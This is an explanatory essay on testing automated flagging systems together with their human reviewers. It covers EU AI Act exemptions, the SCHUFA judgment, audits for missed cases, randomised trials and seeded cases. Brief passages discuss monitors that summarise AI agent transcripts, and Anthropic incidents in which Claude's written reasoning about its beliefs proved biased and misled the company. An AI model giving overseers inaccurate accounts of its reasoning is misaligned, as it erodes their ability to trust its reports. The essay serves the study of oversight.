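If the monitor also writes a summary of what the agent did, the summary may influence a reviewer more than a mark on an image influences a radiologist. A radiologist can look at the whole mammogram, but a reviewer with a transcript of 2,000 actions may read little beyond the summary and the few steps it mentions. People gave more weight to the text messages beside mammograms when the wording was confident, and a confident summary could have a similar effect. A summary could also miscue the reviewer by drawing attention to a harmless step.

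Anthropic's investigation shows how a model's words can mislead people. In July, the company described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning had been biased and that the company should not have relied only on what Claude said it believed. The words came from the agent, not a monitor, but a reviewer who reads only a monitor's summary would face a similar problem.

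Summaries could still help if reviewers can check them as easily as they can check the pronunciation flags on video advertisements. A summary would be that easy to check if it quoted the exact command and linked to its place in the transcript. If it stated only that the agent "acted recklessly", the reviewer would have to trust the monitor or read the whole session.

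## When the law treats flagging as part of the decision

The European Union's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including many for sensitive areas such as education, employment, public benefits and border control. Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of these areas if it does not "materially influence" decisions and meets at least one of four conditions. A company may therefore have to judge whether its system's flags influence decisions before any reviewer has seen a flag.

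Some of the duties concern how flags influence reviewers. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must enable the people who oversee it to remain aware of automation bias. People seriously affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask what role the system played. Neither rule applies to an exempt system.

### The four conditions

The Act's preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 53*, explains material influence as an impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making". Software that polishes the wording of an official's letter without changing the decision in it has no such impact.

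The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the four conditions. Most of the examples below come from the draft.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
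| (b) It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Comparing a teacher's finished grades with the teacher's usual pattern | Proposing a new grade |
| (d) It performs a task that prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefit claim | Evaluating the claim |

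The Commission published the draft in May 2026. A companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the public consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, so details may change.

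Under the draft, the conditions describe tasks that typically have no material influence, and a provider whose system meets one of them does not have to measure influence or assess risk separately. However, the provider must interpret the conditions narrowly and in line with the aim of avoiding material influence. Article 6(3) could also support a stricter reading, in which a system must both meet a condition and have no material influence in practice. The difference matters most for software that checks finished decisions, because its flags can change the outcome.

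### Checking finished decisions

Suppose a teacher usually fails 10% of pupils but fails 9 out of 30 on one exam. If neither the pupils nor the exam had changed, there would be about a 0.2% chance of nine or more failures, so a grading check flags the results. The teacher may have been too strict, or the exam may have been harder than usual. If the software also shows that seven of the nine pupils lost most of their marks on the same question, a reviewer can reread those answers to find out which.

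For the grading check to qualify under condition (c), the teacher must have finished every step of the assessment before the software makes its comparison. The software may compare the grades with earlier ones, but it may not infer the teacher's criteria from past grades and use them to propose a new mark. A person must also review the work before the flag can change a grade, in a way the European Commission describes as "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer has to consider what the teacher considered as well as the software's result. Under the draft, the software should therefore give information about a discrepancy as well as flag it.

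Condition (b) also covers some flags on finished work, but the resulting improvement must not change anyone's rights or legal or economic position. Condition (c) allows flags to influence outcomes, but only through a proper review. The comparison may inform that review, which may replace the original assessment.

A proper review of each flagged grade does not make the whole procedure neutral. Suppose 20 of 1,000 grades are too high and 20 are too low, and an exam board sets the software to flag only unusually generous grades. It flags 15 of the 20 that are too high, and reviewers correctly lower all 15. Those 15 pupils lose marks, and nobody gains any. The choice of which grades to review has changed the results, much as the choice of which benefit requests to review did for groups A and B.

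The software also measures consistency rather than accuracy. If a teacher has always marked one group of pupils too harshly, the harsh grades fit the pattern and the software does not flag them. If the teacher starts to mark that group fairly, the software may flag the fair grades. A provider could reduce this problem by comparing the teacher with other teachers, but that would not help if the others shared the bias.

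### Why adding a reviewer is not enough

A provider can't make a system exempt just by requiring a person to take the final decision. The European Commission says that human involvement doesn't change a system's intended purpose, which determines whether the system falls into a high-risk category. Human involvement matters only as evidence of the system's task, for example that it merely prepares documents for someone else to assess. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if that oversight exempted them.

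The content of a flag matters too. According to the draft, software that flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them to applicants could count as performing a narrow procedural task. Whether a form has a blank field is a question of fact. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or giving them a score or rank, involves a judgement that is likely to affect the assessment more broadly. The distinction is sensible, but if software that checks for blank fields wrongly treats an optional field as compulsory, an applicant may wait longer for a payment even though no one has judged the merits of the claim.

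A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into small parts. For example, one program might extract facts from claims, another might compare them with old cases, and a third might put suspicious claims at the top of a queue. If their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals, the Commission treats them as one system, even if a part such as the extraction program would be exempt on its own.

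### The profiling exception

A system in a listed high-risk category always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health, finances, behaviour or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height becomes profiling when the purpose is to predict or judge something about them, such as whether they will repay a loan.

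This rule can apply to the person who made the original decision. The European Commission gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's recruitment decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. This software can't be exempt because it profiles the recruiters. In another example, software analyses officials' completed eligibility checks for quality control. The Commission accepts that this could be exempt if it does not propose outcomes for live cases or evaluate the officials' performance, such as for an annual appraisal.

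The line is hard to draw for the grading check, because finding that one teacher's grades have become unusually strict is close to evaluating that teacher's work. But the preamble uses a check on a teacher's grades as its example of an exempt system, so detecting a deviation presumably does not count as profiling by itself. The provider would have a much weaker case for exemption if the software ranked teachers by reliability. It would also have a problem if the software predicted each pupil's grade from their earlier results and flagged pupils who did better than expected, because the software would then be evaluating the pupils.

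### A fraud flag on a live claim

A benefits office in an EU country might use a model like DWP's to flag claims that may be fraudulent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, and granting or refusing those benefits. A provider might argue that the system falls outside the list, and so needs no exemption, because looking for fraud is different from evaluating eligibility. That argument is weaker when the flag determines whether an official checks the claim before paying it.

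If the system is on the list, it meets none of the conditions for an exemption. Estimating the probability of fraud requires a judgement, so it is not a narrow procedural task. The office has not yet assessed the claim, so the model has no completed human work to improve or compare with past decisions. A task can count as preparatory if it gives officials general information, but a fraud score evaluates the individual case. The model also uses claimants' data to predict their behaviour, which is profiling, and that alone would rule out an exemption. The exemption would still be unavailable if a person always decided, as DWP says of its own model.

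Hiding the score from the officials would give the provider a better argument, because the model would then affect only which claims they review. Lawyers could dispute whether this affects the "substance" of a decision. For fraud models, the profiling exception makes that dispute unnecessary, so it may do more than the material influence test to bring systems that select cases for review under the high-risk rules.

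### A ranking of files for review

How the law treats a ranking depends on what the software ranks and when. Sorting benefit claims by order of arrival is a procedural task, but ranking live claims by each claimant's predicted risk of fraud is profiling.

A ranking of cases by the size of the mismatch between the stated wage and the payslip is harder to classify. In an example from the European Commission, customs software that assesses the risk that goods will break the rules is not profiling, even though it uses information about the businesses involved, because it evaluates consignments rather than people. A provider could argue that the wage software likewise evaluates documents. However, the comparison with goods is less convincing because a claimant's wage is part of their economic situation.

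Even if this ranking is not profiling, it would not count as a narrow procedural task, because the draft excludes rankings from that category. The provider could still call the ranking preparatory, but it would have to explain why giving each claim a position in the queue does not evaluate the claim. It might answer that the position affects only the order of the work, but in the SNAP simulation the order affected payments when reviewers ran out of time before reaching the end of the queue. A provider that sells its ranking to offices that can't read every file would therefore have a weak case, since the intended purpose includes the conditions in which it expects customers to use the system.

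Software that ranks completed decisions by how far they depart from the usual pattern is more likely to qualify. An office could use the ranking to choose which decisions to recheck, as long as the software did not profile anyone and each review was done properly.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A system that leaves every decision to a person appears unable to breach this rule.

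The Court of Justice rejected that reading in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and lenders use the scores when deciding on applications. A person refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. The agency described its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

The Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. Applicants could not then use the rules on automated decisions to get an explanation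 from SCHUFA, which had calculated the score, and the bank would usually be unable to explain it.

Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also have safeguards. When the basis is a contract or consent, these include the rights to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

The Court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly on a score. The refusal rate is an imperfect measure of reliance. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 90 of those 95 anyway because of their incomes, the score changed five decisions. If it would have refused only 20 anyway, the score changed 75. Experiments that compare decisions made with and without the score could distinguish these cases.

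### Later rulings

Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the new test to the country's public employment service. The service had developed software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups, which affected the support they could receive. Advisers had the final say. The court held that the calculation could still be an automated decision if advisers relied on it so much that it largely determined a jobseeker's group, and it sent the case back to a lower court.

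In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might help. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

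This kind of explanation would help a person whose claim was flagged. A recently married claimant, for instance, could clear up a mismatch between two surnames. But the rights that come with an automated decision apply only if the flag counts as one, which depends on how the office uses the flag.

### Intended purpose and actual reliance

Under the AI Act, the provider classifies a system by its intended purpose, whereas under the SCHUFA judgment, classification depends on what recipients do with the result. The same system can therefore meet one test and fail the other.

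| Situation | AI Act | Test in the SCHUFA judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Officials approve nearly every claim that a fraud model flags | The model is still high-risk because it profiles claimants | The flag is probably not an automated decision |
| A bank refuses nearly everyone with a low credit score | The scoring system is high-risk because it profiles applicants | The score can be an automated decision |
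| An exam board lowers every grade that software flags, without rereading the work | The software may be exempt if the provider intended a proper review | The flag could be an automated decision if the lower grade seriously affects the pupil |

The last row shows a weakness in relying on intended purpose. The provider can require a proper review in its instructions, but it does not control what a busy exam board does. The Act partly addresses this by giving the board the duties of a provider if it changes the purpose of an exempt system so that the system becomes high-risk. This only helps if someone notices that the reviews are not taking place.

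Relying on actual use has a different weakness, because a flag can influence the result considerably without largely determining it. In the earlier example, reviewers refused 100 honest claimants partly because of the flags, but they still approved 69% of the flagged requests, so a court might well conclude that they did not draw strongly on the flags. Article 22 would then not protect those 100 claimants.

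Article 22 also applies only to decisions with serious effects. A one-day delay to an advance would probably not be serious enough. If a flag automatically suspended someone's benefits for months, the suspension might count as an automated decision whatever the reviewer later decided.

### What changed in 2026

The high-risk rules for these sensitive areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

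The delay happened partly because the technical standards for complying with the rules were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards by then. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a group of digital rights organisations argues that the EU should have provided guidance and resources instead of delaying the safeguards.

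Systems on the market before the new date are subject to the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that has sold one copy of a system by then can keep selling the same design. EDRi warns that this encourages providers to release systems before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office could therefore start using a fraud model in 2027 and run it for almost three years without meeting the high-risk requirements, although data protection law would apply throughout.

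The amendment also reduced what the public can learn about exempt systems. The Commission had proposed to abolish providers' duty to register these systems in an EU database. The final law keeps the duty, but providers no longer have to list the countries where they sell the system or summarise why they consider it exempt. They still have to name the condition they rely on, so a parent could learn that a grading check was registered under condition (c), but not why the provider believed it met that condition.

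The European Union defends the shorter entry as more proportionate, arguing in part that exempt systems do not pose a significant risk. That is true only if providers have classified their systems correctly, and outsiders could use the database to check whether they have.

### Whether the exemption is justified

The case for the exemption is strongest for checks on finished decisions. If a school had to meet all the high-risk requirements before comparing a teacher's grades with earlier ones, it might not check them at all, and wrong grades would stand. The teacher also makes the first assessment independently of the software, although Kunar's experiment with delayed marks suggests that this independence can reduce the good influence of flags as well as the bad.

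EDRi objects that Article 6(3) gives providers too much discretion and that the shorter register makes their choices harder to scrutinise. The Commission's draft partly addresses this objection by interpreting the exemption so narrowly that most fraud flags and risk rankings would fall outside it. Authorities can also reclassify a system, order the provider to correct it, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But they first need a reason to suspect a particular system, and EDRi argues that the researchers and campaigners who might supply one now have less information.

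Authorities can still request the provider's full assessment, which must be written before the system goes on the market. The European Commission expects the assessment to describe the system's purpose, why the system falls into a high-risk category, which condition it meets and why it does not profile people. None of this requires evidence about how reviewers respond to the flags, so a provider could describe a thorough review without testing whether reviewers carry it out.

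## How to test a flagging system together with its reviewers

Testing only a flagging system's accuracy can't show whether the system does any good, because outcomes also depend on what reviewers do with the flags. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports a trial of 2,208 hospital patients with acute kidney injury. An alert combined with a set of recommended treatment steps led staff to diagnose the condition more often and intervene more, but patients did no better than under usual care.

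Accuracy can also understate a tool's value. In the Colorado child protection trial, the score improved decisions even though teams did not investigate more high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills conclude that agencies should judge an algorithm by the resulting decisions as well as by its predictions.

### Testing the detector at a fixed number of alerts

Testing the detector alone is still worthwhile, since it takes little effort and can rule out a bad system early. The fairest comparison sets each system to produce as many flags as reviewers can handle. Suppose an office that can read 575 files is choosing between the system in the main example, which flags 80 of the 100 bad cases, and a rival that flags 90 of them. The rival also flags 10% of sound cases, so it produces 1,080 flags. If staff read 575 of these in random order, they will see only about 48 bad cases. The office should raise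 the rival's threshold until it also produces 575 flags, and then count the bad cases among them.

Developers often report the AUC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that would flag far more cases than the office could review. Two systems with the same AUC can therefore perform quite differently when each flags 575 cases.

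The value of a better detector also depends on which problems it finds. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. But for cancers found only between screenings, the newer version gave the top score to 44.5% and the older one to 45.0%. The upgrade improved the AI mainly on cancers that screening already caught, so it might add little to what radiologists find with the AI's help.

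Systems often perform worse on new cases than on the old ones that developers used for testing. An office can check for this with silent running, also called a silent trial, in which the system scores live cases but the people deciding them don't see the results. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in silent running. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests.

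Silent running can also reveal that a threshold is wrong for local conditions. Google's mammography AI detected 54.1% of cancers in 115,973 past examinations, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the count included cancers that doctors diagnosed up to 39 months later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when the AI then ran silently at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that the threshold needed resetting. Even a small shift can give reviewers many more flags to check. If the false alarm rate in the main example rose from 5% to 8%, the number of flags would rise from 575 to 872.

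Silent trials have no formal guidelines. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review, which found that researchers conduct these trials in widely different ways and that some trials used measures of little clinical value.

### Auditing unflagged cases

An office can't measure the hit rate through silent running unless somebody finds out which unflagged cases were bad. Most offices investigate only the flagged ones. In the main example, investigators would confirm 80 bad cases among the 575 flagged cases and know of no others, so the hit rate would appear to be 100%. Researchers call this error verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects whether anybody checks that the test was right.

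A random audit corrects it. Suppose the office draws 10% of the 9,425 unflagged cases by chance and investigates them fully. On average, it will find two bad cases. Each stands for ten, so the system has missed about 20:

estimated hit rate = bad flagged cases ÷ [bad flagged cases + (bad cases in the audit ÷ share of unflagged cases audited)]

This gives 80 ÷ [80 + (2 ÷ 0.1)], or 80%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a medical example. Of 500 imaginary patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases of disease, or 91%. But the five missed cases represent about 50 among all the patients with normal scans, so the corrected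 hit rate is 57%.

The correction depends heavily on a few cases. If the doctors had found disease in two of the 40 patients instead of five, the corrected hit rate would be 77%, and if they had found it in only one, the rate would be 87%. The audit in the main example has the same weakness. The table shows how often the audit would give each result if the true hit rate were 80%.

| Bad cases found in the audit | Chance of this result | Estimated hit rate |
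|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 89% |
| 2 | 29% | 80% |
| 3 | 19% | 73% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 67% or less |

An office that audits about 940 files therefore still has about a one-in-eight chance of concluding that its system misses nothing. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected hit rate of 100%. They calculate that one missed case would have reduced it to 70%. Offices can get a steadier figure by combining audits, as long as the system stays the same throughout. If the office audits 10% of the unflagged cases in each of ten batches of 10,000, it will find about 20 bad cases, and the margin of error for the hit rate will run from about 74% to 87%.

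The audit must also choose unflagged cases at random. If staff pick the 10% of unflagged files that look oddest to them, they might find eight of the 20 bad cases the system missed. Multiplying by ten would give an estimate of 80 missed cases and a hit rate of 50%, when the true rate is 80%. Employee reports, like those OpenAI compared with its monitor's flags, are not a random sample either.

Auditors also need to apply the same standard to flagged and unflagged cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the best available test, and the researchers used other evidence for the other 74. A benefits office might likewise investigate flagged claims thoroughly but take only a quick look at the unflagged claims it audits. If the quick look misses half of the frauds, the audit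 will find one fraud on average instead of two, and the office will estimate a hit rate of 89%.

### The rule of three

Auditors who find no problems have not shown that the system misses none. If a share p of unflagged cases is bad, the chance that n random cases include no bad ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible value of p is usually taken to be the one that makes this chance 5%. For large samples, that is close to

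upper limit = 3 ÷ n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the "rule of three" to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. Under this rule, if a sample contains no problems, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is about three divided by the sample size. If an office checks 3,000 random unflagged cases and finds no problem, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of problems among unflagged cases is below about 0.1%.

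At ten minutes a case, this audit takes 500 hours, and ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes 5,000. Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the number of cases. If the office handles a million cases and the system correctly flags 8,000 bad ones, a rate of at most 0.1% among the unflagged cases would mean at most about 940 missed cases, and so a hit rate of at least 89%. For AI agents, misbehaviour may occur in one session in a million. Ruling out a rate above that among unflagged sessions would take about 3 million transcripts, which one person, at five minutes each, would need over 120 years to review.

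The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every problem they see. If they miss half, the limit doubles.

An office can save some effort by auditing more of the cases that scored just below the threshold and giving each bad case found there less weight in the estimate of missed cases, but the saving is limited. Suppose 16 of the 20 missed cases are among the 1,000 unflagged cases with the highest scores. Dividing the same 942 audits in the best way between these cases and the rest reduces the typical error in the estimate from about 13 to about 9. The error remains large because each bad case found among the low scores still counts as about 15.

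### Randomising whether reviewers see the flag

Audits measure what the system misses, but not how flags affect the reviewer's judgement. An office can measure that effect by letting the system flag cases as usual and deciding at random whether the reviewer sees each result.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require a cash deposit (cash bail). A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. A recommendation goes further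 than a flag, but the same design works for flags.

The printout seemed to have little effect. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released 705 of 943 people without it and 705 of 948 with it. But the overall rate hid two opposite changes, as the cases in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show:

| Tool's recommendation | Judge required cash bail without the printout | Judge required cash bail with the printout |
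|---|---|---|
| Release | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge became more lenient when the tool recommended release and stricter when it recommended bail. Agreement with the tool rose by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points. An office that compares only its total refusals with and without flags could miss an influence like this.

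Finding out whether the changed decisions were better is harder. Nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved if released without bail, just as a benefits office seldom learns the truth about a claim it refused. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can get around this problem. The table applies their method to the counts of new crimes that Imai and colleagues published.

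| Share of all cases | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Released, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Because the assignment was effectively random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no crime if released. With the printout, the share of people who were released and committed no crime was 0.7 percentage points higher, so the share who received unnecessary bail must have been 0.7 points lower. We can calculate this difference even though we don't know how many people received unnecessary bail in either group. The share who were released and then committed a crime also fell by 1.1 points. Together, the two kinds of mistake fell by just under two points.

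In general:

change in harm = change in bad cases let through − (W × change in sound cases let through)

Both changes are shares of all cases, and W is the harm of stopping a sound case divided by the harm of letting a bad one through. The calculation above sets W to 1.

The margin of error for the new-crime result is about seven points in either direction, so the result is consistent with either a worthwhile improvement or real harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. They also estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime, largely by requiring unnecessary bail.

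The method depends on two conditions. The person whose case it is must not know whether the judge saw the score, because knowing might change how that person behaves. Seeing the score in one case must also not affect how the judge decides other cases. To make the second condition more plausible, the researchers used only each person's first arrest in the study. But reviewers who see flags on half of their cases may learn to look for the same signs in the other half, or search less carefully in both. The difference between the two halves would then understate the flags' influence.

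Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising whole offices, or reviewers who work separately, instead of cases. But they need many offices or reviewers, because one unusually strict office can distort a small trial. Grimon and Mills point out that the Wisconsin trial involved a single judge, so we can learn little from it about how judges in general would respond.

### Separating selection from judgement

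A trial that varies only whether reviewers see flags can't measure the effect of choosing which cases to review. For that, an office has to let chance choose some of the cases as well. Combining the two gives a two-by-two design. The office randomly divides its incoming cases into four streams and reviews the same number from each:

| | Reviewers see whether the system flagged the case | Reviewers do not see it |
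|---|---|---|
| The system chooses the cases for review | Stream 1 | Stream 2 |
| Chance chooses the cases for review | Stream 3 | Stream 4 |

Reviewers see no flags in streams 2 and 4, so comparing these streams isolates the effect of how cases are selected. Comparing streams 1 and 2 isolates the flag's effect on reviewers' judgement, because the system chooses the cases in both.

Suppose that each stream receives 10,000 cases like those in the main example and that the office reviews 575 of them and approves the rest. Reviewers who see no flags refuse 60% of the bad cases they read and 4% of the sound ones. When they see that the system has flagged a case, they refuse 80% of bad cases and 10% of sound ones. When they see that it has not, they refuse 40% and 2%. The average results would be:

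| Stream | Bad cases refused | Sound cases refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System chooses, flags visible | 64 | 50 |
| 2. System chooses, flags hidden | 48 | 20 |
| 3. Chance chooses, flags visible | 4 | 14 |
| 4. Chance chooses, flags hidden | 3 | 23 |

Selection alone lets the office stop 45 more frauds and refuse slightly fewer honest people. Making the flags visible stops another 16 frauds but leads to 30 more wrongful refusals. An office that compared only streams 1 and 4 would see a large improvement in fraud detection and might never learn that hidden flags could achieve most of that improvement.

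In stream 3, where the office picks cases at random, visible flags can have the opposite effect on honest people, because most of the cases have no flag and reviewers treat unflagged cases more leniently. Separate experiments on selection and judgement could miss this. However, reviewers must not know how the office chose their files, or those in stream 2 may guess that most of their files have a flag.

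DWP mixes a control group with flagged requests and doesn't tell reviewers which is which. This control group resembles streams 2 and 4, so it can help to measure selection, but not the effect of showing DWP's reviewers the flags.

An office that can't randomise may be able to compare cases just above and just below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, claims that score 0.69 and 0.71 are much alike, but only the second gets a flag. Grimon and Mills note that this method measures effects only around the cutoff. It also can't separate selection from judgement if the flag both sends the case to a reviewer and tells the reviewer that it is suspicious.

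### Seeded cases

Another way to test reviewers is to give them cases with a known answer. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software shows whether the threat was real or projected. Many airports must retrain screeners who miss too many projected threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

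With seeded cases, testers can learn whether a screener would catch a bomb without waiting for a real one, and a miss puts no passenger at risk. The owner of a flagging system could seed some problems that the system flags and others that it misses, then compare how often reviewers catch each kind. The owner could also give reviewers old files with known answers and randomly assigned flags. This would show how readily reviewers follow a wrong flag, without harming a real claimant.

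Seeded test cases have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged that 34% of these images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were more common when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%). Screeners at this airport caught 88% of projected threats on average. If they had recognised every unrealistic image and caught all of those threats, their hit rate on the realistic ones would have been 82%. The study did not test whether screeners used the flaws to spot threats.

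Frequent seeds can also mislead because people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, so the seeds may improve the performance they are supposed to measure. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which short periods with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report targets. The effect lasted into later periods when targets were rare again.

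This may be useful if the airport keeps seeding images permanently, because the measured hit rate would then describe screeners under their normal working conditions. A hit rate measured with seeds would be a poor guide to later performance in an office that seeds cases for one month and then stops. Greater readiness to report a target can also increase false alarms, so a benefits office that tests its staff with many fake fraud cases might cause them to refuse more honest people.

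A precise result can require so many seeds that bad cases become much more common than usual. To measure reviewers' catch rate on unflagged problems to within about ten percentage points, an office needs roughly 100 seeds. Adding them to the 9,425 unflagged cases in the main example would raise the share of bad cases sixfold, from 0.21% to 1.26%. Spreading the same seeds over ten times as many cases would raise the share only to 0.32%.

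Feedback itself affects how reviewers perform. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people missed more rare targets when they learned after every case whether they had been right, because they kept finding out that nothing was there and so learned how rare targets were. If an office gave feedback only on seeded problems, its reviewers would learn to think that problems are common.

Even if seeds improve attention, other methods may work just as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting seeds into a simulated screening task did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

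### Outcomes that reviewers do not decide

A test of the whole system should use outcomes that the reviewers did not decide, such as the hospital records in the Colorado child protection trial, because refusals are a poor measure of fraud.

The largest example in breast screening is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

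The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last scheduled one. Screening may have missed these cancers, and counting them does not rely on the screening radiologists' judgement.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
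| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error ran from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly did. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and the AI reduced the radiologists' workload. These results are good evidence that the combined system can work at least as well as two radiologists in a programme like Sweden's.

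The gain in sensitivity should be interpreted cautiously because it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, while there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78%. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have appeared at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused illness. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which makes it less likely that the AI mainly found harmless ones. The trial does not report whether fewer women died.

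The trial also cannot separate the effect of the AI's sorting from that of its marks because, as Lund University confirms, the same group received both. Giving a second reading only to high-scoring mammograms might have reduced detection, while the marks increased it by more. Or the marks might have had little effect, and a single radiologist might have read more carefully without a colleague as backup. The overall result could also hide additional missed cancers among women with low scores, if gains among those with high scores outweighed them. Researchers could separate the two effects with another two-by-two trial, in which some radiologists read mammograms that the AI has sorted but not marked, and others read ones it has marked but not sorted.

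In ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set limit, radiologists discussed the mammogram even if neither of the first two readers had selected it. The AI could therefore affect which cases were discussed, but it could not lead the first two readers to overlook a cancer by leaving it unmarked.

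### The ethics and cost of testing

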